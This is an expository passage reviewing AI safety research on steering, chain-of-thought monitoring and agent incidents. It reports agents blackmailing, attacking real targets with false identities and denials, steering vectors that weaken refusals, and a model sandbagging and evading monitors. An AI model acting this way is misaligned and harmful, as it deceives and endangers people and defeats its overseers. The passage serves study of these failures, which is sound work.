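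In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, Gomez (2025) gave ten models a channel for raising concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Blackmail fell from about 39% of runs to about 1%. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on the lack of an acceptable alternative, which supports the complaint that the scenarios are artificial. Operators could build a similar channel. A medical practice, for example, could let its assistant put a decision on hold and refer it to a named member of staff.

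### Outside the scope of a test

In July 2026, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) produced similar behaviour against real people. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

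The counts differ greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are rough, and the runs were not fully independent. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company's write-up of AISI's technical report, explains that GPT-5.6 Sol took over an account that a Mythos 5 run had left behind. The GPT model might have stayed within its scope if it had run alone.

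Chaos Labs reports that the agents' prompt named the networks in and out of scope, but did not say how the agents could use the public internet and did not forbid them to manipulate people. AISI confirms that it gave no specific instruction on either point, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed one. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In several runs, the prompt mistakenly marked the intended way into the network as out of scope, which left the agent believing that no permitted solution existed.

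AISI had prompted AI agents to attack computers, though not the ones they went on to attack, so the word "unprompted" in Out-Law News' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* needs some care. Willison (2026) was not surprised at all that agents with open internet access and no filters began to attack real targets. He was more surprised that AISI had placed no restrictions on their network access.

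Unclear instructions explain only part of what happened. Some agents went out of scope even when their prompt contained everything they needed to solve the task properly. In the most serious case, the agent seems to have first wrongly concluded from a few coincidental names that an unrelated project belonged to the exercise. A rule about scope can't prevent that kind of error, because the agent may apply the rule and still count the project as in scope. After another person warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second false account to support the denial, which is harder to explain as a mistake.

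The agent may still have thought these people were part of the simulation. AISI has mixed evidence on this and can't say with certainty when the agent understood it was acting in the real world. According to Scientific American, AISI's report nevertheless described the incident as the clearest example the institute had seen of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

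According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the task they had been set. This fits both Soares's prediction that agents good at long tasks will push past obstacles and Christiano's point that the target can come from the prompt. The agents understood their written goal, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected, but they did not keep to the limits on how to pursue it, some of which nobody had written down. AISI could test how much those omissions mattered by repeating the runs in a sealed copy of the internet, with and without a sentence that forbids contact with anyone outside the range.

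In four other incidents, reported by Anthropic, Claude attacked real companies during tests built by an outside partner. The developers' safeguards were again off, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An agent that attacks a real company because it was told it was in a simulation has not clearly disobeyed anyone, so these incidents are weaker evidence that models ignore their instructions. METR is to investigate them independently.

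All of these were security tests, in which agents are asked to break into systems. Experiments by Irregular, an AI security testing company, suggest that the problem can also arise in ordinary work. Its agents received routine tasks with no instructions about security or attacks, only common encouragements such as to be creative or to treat the task as urgent. When they met obstacles such as "access denied" messages, they decided on their own that an attack was the way to finish the job. The experiments show that this can happen under conditions Irregular chose, but not how often a typical AI office assistant would do it.

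AISI now plans to restrict internet access more tightly and to monitor tests while they run, so that software can block out-of-scope actions. It also says that containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries.

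## How precisely can a model be steered, and by whom?

Developers can change a model's behaviour a lot with one sentence or a small adjustment to its internal numbers, but they rarely change only what they meant to. Steering a model towards a trait unrelated to safety has often made its safety training easier to bypass with prompts. Attackers can use many of the same methods, especially when the model's weights are public.

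### Measuring a change

Steerability is how reliably an intervention moves a model's behaviour to the intended result. Measuring it requires comparing the requested change with the change the model made, and checking for changes nobody requested. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, did this for models that rewrite text. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so a judge model's mistakes could not affect the scores.

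Each text is then a point in a space with four dimensions. Let *z₀* be the original text, *z** the text the user wants and *ẑ* the text the model returns. The steering error is the distance between *z** and *ẑ*. It has one part *e₁* that lies along the requested change and another part *e₂* at right angles to it, which give two measures:

miscalibration = |e₁| / |z* − z₀|

side effects = |e₂| / |ẑ − z₀|

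Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or fell short of the requested change, as a share of that change. The second measure is the size of the unrequested change relative to the model's whole change.

Suppose the medical practice wants a leaflet that is easier to read but just as formal. The original scores 0.7 for difficulty and 0.6 for formality, and the practice wants 0.3 and 0.6. The model returns a leaflet that scores 0.4 and 0.3. Difficulty fell by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Formality also fell by 0.3, so the total change is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 and the side effects are 0.3/0.42 ≈ 0.71. Someone who checked only reading difficulty would conclude that the model had made three quarters of the requested change, and would miss that the leaflet had become less formal.

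Side effects of this size were typical. The best model in the study, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side effect of 0.718. Larger models were more accurate in the size of their changes, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but their side effects were nearly as large as those of smaller models.

Some side effects seem to come from associations between traits. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make it more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when the user wanted opposite directions. Telling a model not to change anything else still left large side effects.

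Generating several rewrites and keeping the closest helped more. The best of four attempts by Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, compared with 0.429 for a single attempt by the much stronger GPT-4.1. The small model could therefore produce good rewrites but seldom did so on the first attempt. This approach takes a lot of compute, because doubling the number of attempts reduced the median error by at most 0.031.

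Chang and colleagues also trained the 8B model directly to reduce its steering error, using only difficulty and formality. The mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The side-effect comparison favors the untrained model, because it returned the text unchanged for 13.2% of the prompts and unchanged text has no side effects. Many safety tests also give good scores to a model that does nothing.

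These experiments' method matters for safety because it checks properties that nobody asked the model to change, although the experiments did not measure safety itself. Researchers have since checked refusals in the same way, mostly using a more direct steering method.

### Adding a direction to the internal state

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal numerical states while it runs. At each layer of the network, the model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. To find a direction for a trait such as flattery, researchers collect *n* prompts *p*, each with one answer *y⁺* that shows the trait and another *y⁻* that does not. They run the model on both and average the difference:

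v = (1/n) Σ [h(p, y⁺) − h(p, y⁻)]

While the model answers a new request, software replaces *h* with *h* + *av*. The number *a* sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the trait. If *h* had only two numbers, the flattering answers might average (3, 1) and the blunt ones (1, 2), which gives *v* = (2, −1). With *a* = −0.5, a state of (4, 2) becomes (3, 2.5).

Steering with a vector requires no retraining, and compaction can't delete the vector because it takes up no room in the context window. However, an ordinary instruction often works better. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two small Gemma 2 models work particular concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, relevance to the user's request and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic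 mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples. Among the methods that alter internal states, only the researchers' own was competitive. Sparse autoencoders, networks that break internal states down into many features that people can label, did poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the finding about sparse autoencoders. When they used supervision to select and label the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's fine-tuning reference. This suggests that the features were better than the original test implied, but using them takes more work than adding a sentence to the prompt.

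*AxBench* penalises a bridge that makes the answer irrelevant or garbled, but it doesn't check whether the steered model has become easier to misuse.

### Traits that weaken refusals

Models trained to be safe sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five steering methods, and all of them reduced such refusals. The methods also largely preserved the models' general abilities and their refusals of plainly harmful requests. Most developers would think to check both. But the steered models became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the researchers had designed the steering to preserve refusals.

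The same pattern appeared in a second task. Models steered to trust a supplied document over their own memory did so, but irrelevant or misleading documents also influenced them more. This would be a bad tradeoff for an email assistant that reads messages from strangers. None of these models had more than 8 billion weights, so larger models may behave differently.

Steering a model towards a trait unrelated to refusal can still weaken its refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards traits such as openness and self-awareness and measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed this rate by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50,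 depending on the trait.

Whether steering towards a trait raised or lowered attack success was hard to guess from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised it, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Li and colleagues explain this with a 2024 finding by Arditi and others that a single internal direction largely controls whether a model refuses. If a trait's vector points partly against that direction, adding the vector weakens refusals, whatever the trait is.

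For the attack with the clearest results, the overlap between *v* and *r* explained at least 85% of the variation in effect among traits in five of the six models. In the smallest model it explained almost nothing. As a causal test, the researchers removed the overlapping part from each vector:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

where *r* has length 1. If the overlap were the whole cause, this should have removed the effect on attack success. In the five larger models, it removed only about 15% to 25%. The researchers suggest that refusals depend on more than one direction, or that later layers of the network partly rebuild what they removed.

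The vectors that lowered attack success did not necessarily improve the model either. One that pointed along *r* also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. An operator who looked only at jailbreaks would have mistaken the drop in successful attacks for better safety.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove. Rather than assume that it was *r*, they let an optimisation procedure search for one whose removal would restore refusals of harmful requests, with limits on any loss of the intended effect and any rise in refusals of harmless ones. They tested three traits under seven attack conditions, three of which used attacks that the procedure had not seen. The table gives average attack success:

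| Model | Not steered | Steered | Steered, with *r* removed | Steered, with the learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept most or all of the intended effect, from 88% on average for Qwen2.5 14B to 113% for Llama 3.1 8B. They raised refusals of harmless but borderline requests by at most about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors.

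One of the three traits was corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction from people, which an owner would want to strengthen. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards it raised attack success by 18 points, apparently because the model became more accommodating to attackers as well as to its owner. The corrected vector made the model just as corrigible but raised attack success by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes separate useful compliance from dangerous compliance. However, it covers only three small models and traits that the researchers chose because they were easy to steer. Someone with access to the model's internal states also has to repeat the search for every new vector.

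Operators may also steer models for routine reasons, such as formatting output. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model to produce JSON, a standard data format, raised the success rate of one automated attack from 20% to 26%. Steering it to comply more readily raised the rate to 34%. An operator who steered a booking assistant to format appointments correctly would have no obvious reason to retest whether it still refuses harmful requests.

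A steering vector can also reproduce the effects of bad training in a model that never received it. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and recorded how this changed its internal states. They then added the average change to the original model, Qwen3.5-27B, which had given almost no harmful answers. It gave harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested, most of which had nothing to do with code. Vectors derived from bad medical advice and risky financial advice also had broad effects. Cao and colleagues mention signs of similar risks in *Persona Vectors* (Chen and others, 2025), a study of steering towards character traits.

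The researchers made these vectors from deliberately harmful training, so the results don't show that ordinary vectors are this dangerous. They are a reason to test a vector from an unknown source at several strengths and on subjects far from its stated purpose. Harmful answers became more common as the strength *a* rose, then less common at high strengths as the model's output broke down. A steered model can therefore look safe because it no longer writes coherent text.

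### One sentence in either direction

A short instruction can also produce very large changes. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) measured how far prompts could push models towards or away from steps useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, escaping monitoring or copying themselves. Hoscilowicz added one of two short suffixes to the scenarios in a test called InstrumentalEval. One suffix emphasised finishing the objective without interruption and keeping the ability to act, while the other required transparency and acceptance of human overrides.

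A judge model, GPT-5.2, then labelled each response by whether it proposed or endorsed a power-seeking or evasive step. Hoscilowicz tested two sizes of Qwen3, each in three versions: a base model not trained to follow instructions, an "Instruct" version trained to follow them, and a "Thinking" version that reasons at greater length.

| Model | Power-seeking or evasive, first suffix | Power-seeking or evasive, second suffix | Difference in points |
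|---|---|---|---|
| 4B Base | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| 4B Instruct | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| 4B Thinking | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| 30B Base | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| 30B Instruct | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| 30B Thinking | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

The models trained to follow instructions shifted the most, both towards this behaviour and away from it. Their training let an owner suppress the behaviour with one sentence, but also let anyone else bring it out with a different sentence.

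The paper reports 76 scenarios, but its percentages for the 30B Instruct model fit 58 and 2 responses out of 71. Hoscilowicz excluded nonsensical responses but says that only base models produced them, which leaves five scenarios unexplained. These can't account for the result, because even if all five had gone against it under both suffixes, the rates would be 58 and 7 out of 76, a difference of 67 percentage points.

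Hoscilowicz reports no results without a suffix, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two suffixes comes from the first making the models worse and how much from the second making them better. The second suffix also forbids several things the judge was looking for, so the study partly tests whether models obey an explicit prohibition. Some of the improvement came from refusals to answer. The 30B Instruct model refused in 19.72% of cases under the second suffix and 12.68% under the first.

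Each model wrote a single answer and took no action. A model that says it would accept a shutdown may not accept one halfway through a long task, as the shutdown experiments showed. Hoscilowicz says that the judge was automatic, that the wording of the prompts may matter, and that differences of a few points mean little. This last caution also applies to the suggestion that larger models are easier to restrain, because the Instruct model's improvement from 4.23% to 2.82% with size is a change from three responses to two.

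Hoscilowicz wanted to test the assumption that models become harder to control as they become more capable. The models tested had at most 30 billion weights, so the results can't settle that question for the most capable systems. They show that a model that readily writes about evading its owners can almost stop doing so when one sentence is changed.

### A control that works for anyone

Hoscilowicz distinguishes between how reliably a model's builders and legitimate users can get the behaviour they intend (authorised steerability) and how easily attackers can get behaviour the builders have forbidden (unauthorised steerability). Safety requires high authorised steerability and security requires low unauthorised steerability, but a model that its owner can redirect easily may be just as easy for an attacker to redirect.

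The experiment makes this dilemma plausible but doesn't measure it. The differences in the table compare two instructions that the models received separately, whereas an attacker usually has to overcome an owner's instruction that is still in the context window. A better test, which Hoscilowicz did not run, would put the owner's rule in the system prompt and the opposite instruction in a user's message or a retrieved document, then count how often the model follows each. Training models to rank instructions by their source is one attempt to separate the two kinds of steerability, and the corrected corrigibility vector suggests that they can be separated.

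The philosopher Inchul Yum argues that language agents are easier to misuse and concludes that they are probably worse for safety overall. He weighs benefits such as better cancer detection and productivity tools against harms such as cyberattacks and wider surveillance, and judges the harms greater. He thinks other successful methods of alignment would have the same problem. Kirk-Giannini sets out this argument in *Is Alignment Unsafe?* and then replies to it.

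Kirk-Giannini agrees that misuse is a serious danger and that there may be difficult trade-offs. His main objection is that Yum makes the wrong comparison. He argues that an alignment method should be judged by the difference it makes compared with ordinary progress without it. Better computer vision will improve both surveillance and cancer detection whether or not anyone solves alignment, so neither counts for or against an alignment method.

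He also points out that Yum's list of harms omits a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI, which is the harm that language agents are supposed to prevent. Let *m* be the reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe, *u* the increase in the probability of catastrophic misuse, and *D_m* and *D_u* how bad each would be. The method improves safety if

m × D_m > u × D_u.

If the two catastrophes are equally bad, a method that reduces the probability of the first from 10% to 4% is worth adopting if it raises the probability of the second only from 3% to 5%, but not if it raises it to 12%. These figures are invented, and neither philosopher estimates *u*.

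According to Kirk-Giannini, Yum comes closest to such a comparison when he claims that misaligned systems often produce harmless chaos, such as a comical mistranslation of a name. Kirk-Giannini replies that people who fear a catastrophe are worried about advanced agents that competently pursue the wrong goal, and that the failures of simple software offer little reassurance about such agents. This reply shows that Yum has not established his conclusion, but not that the opposite is true. The AI Security Institute's tests, in which agents skilfully attacked real targets, are a reason to take the competent pursuit of wrong goals seriously.

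### Open weights and hosted access

The size of *u* depends partly on who has the weights. A developer can publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter the model, or keep them on its own servers and let customers send requests.

| Way to redirect the model | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Write a prompt | Any user, and the provider can monitor requests | Any user, with no provider in between |
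| Replace the system prompt | The provider or the business that runs the product | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Add a steering vector | The provider | Anyone who runs a copy |
| Fine-tune the weights | The provider, and customers if it offers the service | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power |
| Repair a weakness later | The provider, for every user | Each person who holds a copy, if they choose to |

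If an attacker can't get an open-weight model to comply through prompts, they can change the model itself. Hoscilowicz notes that people with the weights can remove a model's trained refusals, and calls preventing unauthorised steering of capable open models an unsolved engineering problem. Hosting a model without releasing its weights blocks the most direct methods, but attackers can still use prompts, which were enough for the adaptive attacker to extract every secret from several hosted models.

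Open weights also have advantages for safety. The activation steering experiments above used open models, because researchers need access to a model's internal states to run them. If a provider adds a steering vector to a hosted model, outsiders can test only the model's answers. A medical practice that runs an open model on its own computers can keep patients' messages away from an AI company and keep using the version it has tested. A hosted model's provider can also redirect it for every customer, so customers have to trust whoever is authorised to do so.

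Three proposals aim to make releasing weights less risky. Developers could try to remove a dangerous ability instead of training the model to refuse to use it, so that an attacker who stripped out the refusals would gain little. They could also try to prepare the weights so that small amounts of further training either fail to change the targeted behaviour or damage the model's other abilities. Hoscilowicz considers this kind of tamper resistance a deterrent rather than a full defence. Encryption could let people run a model without being able to read or edit its weights, but it is still orders of magnitude too slow for large models. According to Hoscilowicz, withholding the weights is currently the only widely used way to keep a model easy for its developers to steer while making it harder for attackers to do so.

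## Does the text a system writes show what it is doing?

A medical practice that cannot inspect its model's weights can still read what the model writes. That text is usually a good guide to what the model is doing when a task is so hard that the model has to work through it in writing. On easier tasks, the text can omit or misstate what led to the model's action. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, revealed less than the previous model's.

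### Why the designs rely on readable text

Limited memory, divided work and written objectives all depend on people being able to check a system by reading its text. DeChant wants an agent's memories to be readable so that people can correct or delete them. In Drexler's design, critics have to understand a plan before they can object to it. In *Role architectures*, he also asks for memory that auditors can interpret, so that they can trace where knowledge came from and how the system used it. He warns that trade-offs with capability may make this difficult.

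Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go further. They argue that the sentences in a language agent's files determine what it believes and wants, because the scaffold bases every plan on them, so anyone who reads them can find out what the agent is trying to do. They accept that the neural network that turns goals into plans is opaque, but note that a person's neurons are too, and people still explain one another's behaviour by their reasons.

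The main objection is that a stored sentence does nothing until the model interprets it. Given the goal "keep patients' families informed", one model might send a mother her adult son's test results while another might ask the son first, even though the file is the same. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the written goals were harmless business aims, so reading them would not have warned anyone. A reader of the forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture. For an agent, much of what the text leaves out is in the model's weights.

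Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and others, in which a remark such as "I think the answer is (B)" swayed two early models, which then justified B without mentioning the remark. They gave this limited weight because they thought language agents would not receive biased prompts and because GPT-4 did not make the same mistake in their own trial. The first reason does not hold for an assistant that reads strangers' emails or remembers its user's opinions, and tests on newer models have since weakened the second.

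Drexler conceded that using human language "does not ensure interpretability by humans". A commenter had predicted that AI systems talking to each other in human language would start to encode things in it that human readers can't see, and that more training would make this worse. Another had compared the effect to lawyers' jargon. Drexler expected capable models to be able to explain other models' messages, but thought it unwise to rely on this.

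He would therefore require the proposals to be clear and accept that people may not understand the discussion that produced them. A plan has to specify concrete actions, which makes it at least partly understandable. This division is sensible, but it makes safety depend heavily on the final check. Someone who reads "install this update on every computer" knows what will happen next but not what the update is for.

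### Readable, faithful and sufficient

Text is readable if a person can understand it. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the system's action, and sufficient if someone could predict that action from the text alone.

Suppose the practice has one appointment left on Friday, and Mr Hale and Ms Ortiz have both emailed to ask for it. The assistant writes, "Both have waited three weeks and report similar pain. I will decide by medical urgency," and offers it to Mr Hale. A staff member then reruns the assistant with the emails in reverse order. It writes the same two sentences but offers the appointment to Ms Ortiz.

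Those sentences are readable, but they aren't faithful, because the assistant chose by the order of the emails rather than by urgency. They aren't sufficient either, because the same words preceded opposite choices. If the assistant had added "Mr Hale's case is more urgent", staff could have predicted the offer, but the explanation would still have been false.

Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of what it is doing. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reviewed 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer or action. It estimates that 244 of them treat this text as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 do.

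### Tests with planted hints

To test faithfulness, experimenters need to know something that influenced the model's answer, so they usually plant an influence themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and others, 2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what changed their answers. As Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation is not a sign of a more faithful one. When training led models to exploit hints more often,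 they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, putting hints toward wrong answers in the prompts. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the models as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

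| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

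The two columns differ partly because the phrase search counted any statement that a professor believed something, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's view. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in the Anthropic study but 74.8% in Young's, where the hints were more explicit and the judge had a broader idea of what counts as an acknowledgment. The hosted model may also have changed. The pattern across hints is therefore more informative than the individual percentages.

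The models were least likely to mention a hint when it was a claim about their own earlier answer, according to Claude Sonnet 4's count. This is worrying for agents with persistent memory, because they regularly receive text about what they did before. The models mentioned hints that involved cheating more often, which is better news for anyone who monitors reasoning for rule-breaking.

How much people can learn also depends on which text they see. A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. A medical practice that keeps only the replies sent to patients would therefore lose most of the evidence.

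Unfaithful reasoning can also occur without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gave models ordinary yes-or-no questions and looked for inconsistencies, such as arguing for the same answer to two questions whose answers should be opposite. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely.

### Is an omission a false explanation?

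In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A model performs many computations in parallel, and a short explanation has to leave most of them out. They tested three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They then applied other tests to the ones that failed. One replaced the whole explanation with three dots to see if the answer changed, which would mean that the model had been using the text. Another made the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning. For one of the models, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

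They also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer in *n* attempts and mentions the hint in *c* of them. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts chosen at random mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for one model at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is consistent with incompleteness.

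This measure is too generous for monitoring. If a model mentions the hint in 16 of 128 attempts, faithful@1 is only 0.125, but faithful@16 is about 0.90. A monitor usually has only one explanation to read for the action the agent is about to take. The other tests do show that a model can use its written reasoning without mentioning everything that influenced it, but an operator would still need to know about an omitted influence such as an attacker's email.

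### When the model has to write its reasoning down

Monitoring a model's reasoning text can be useful even if the text doesn't fully explain what the model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why the text may reveal misbehaviour. A model may need to write out its reasoning to complete a hard task, or it may tend to do so even when it doesn't need to. The first reason is stronger, because a model could lose that tendency.

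The Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all leading models, processes each token through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it back. Suppose, as a simplification, that a network can perform 50 successive steps for each token. To solve a problem with 500 steps, each depending on the last, it would have to write down intermediate results about ten times. Models learn from human writing, so by default people can understand these intermediate results.

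Korbak and colleagues give examples of agents that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating, or wrote that they were transferring money because a website had instructed them to. But the incriminating reasoning might stay inside the network while the text looks harmless. Some harmful acts, such as deleting an inbox, also need little reasoning.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested whether a model's need to write affects how well its text shows what it is doing. The models received mathematics problems that they couldn't solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others were puzzles that the models couldn't solve without writing. The problems weren't multiple-choice, so lucky guesses were unlikely.

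The clues that METR copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were simple enough for the models to use without writing anything, so there was no strong reason to expect them in the text. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Many of the others would have failed a stricter test. In METR's invented example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The model gives a false source for the calculation, but a reader can still follow how it got 23.

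METR also had another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the first model had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly judged that no clue had been used in 96.2% of those without. It did almost as well on the simple clues, so a model's reasoning can reveal that it used a clue even when it doesn't acknowledge doing so.

If misbehaviour were rare, most alarms at these rates would be false. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 100 of 100,000 tasks. A detector with METR's rates would catch about 99 of these cases but also raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. Korbak and colleagues note that such a monitor can still be useful when the system can easily generate another action to replace a flagged one.

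METR's setting also made detection easier. The problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a proper derivation was probably suspicious. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and that prompt may also have encouraged them to mention the clues. The results held despite modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning, though newer models may be better at hiding it.

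### What weakens monitoring

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes, and several ordinary training decisions can reduce it. If developers reward reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to hide harmful reasoning instead of giving it up. Rewarding only the final answer avoids this pressure, but Korbak and colleagues warn that with enough such training the reasoning could drift away from ordinary language. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a badly chosen reward can make reasoning harder to monitor.

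Developers can track how easy a model's reasoning is to monitor, as long as they don't train on the measurement. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a model to score reasoning for legibility (roughly, whether the text is readable) and coverage (roughly, whether it includes enough of the reasoning). It advises against using the scores as a training goal, because a model could learn to raise its scores without becoming easier to monitor. The scores don't account for models that strategically hide things.

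OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

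OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning in coded text, and suggests that the risk of the model evading monitoring may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits Korbak and colleagues' argument. The strongest evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. But OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, also reports a decline in monitorability on the company's standard evaluations. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline appears at most output lengths, so shorter outputs don't fully explain it.

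OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. If the monitors relied partly on reasoning text, some of the drop could reflect missing evidence rather than better behaviour. A comparison based only on the agents' actions would help separate the two. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that these could include monitoring models' internal states, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

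Part of the concern is about Astra's design, which Fortune (2026) describes as a looped Transformer, a network that runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. In the example above, a network that ran its layers four times could perform 200 steps per token, so the problem would have to pass through the text only about three times. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that looping does not by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger model could also need to write less. Several experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further.

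### If memory and messages were vectors

Agents could also pass information to one another, or to their own later sessions, as vectors (lists of numbers like those inside the model). In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) argued for such a medium because it could express more than words and would be easier to compute with. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can carry up to 64,000 bits.

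Drexler thought that well-structured vectors might lead to more interpretable systems than today's models, and he later suggested that designers make them explainable on purpose. Unless designers do this, people would lose several checks that earlier experiments relied on. Salle and colleagues could read a summary to find out whether it had dropped a user's rule, because it was in words. METR could study the message board in the Hugging Face incident because people and other models could read the agents' messages. A medical practice that wanted to delete everything about one patient couldn't search a collection of vectors for her name.

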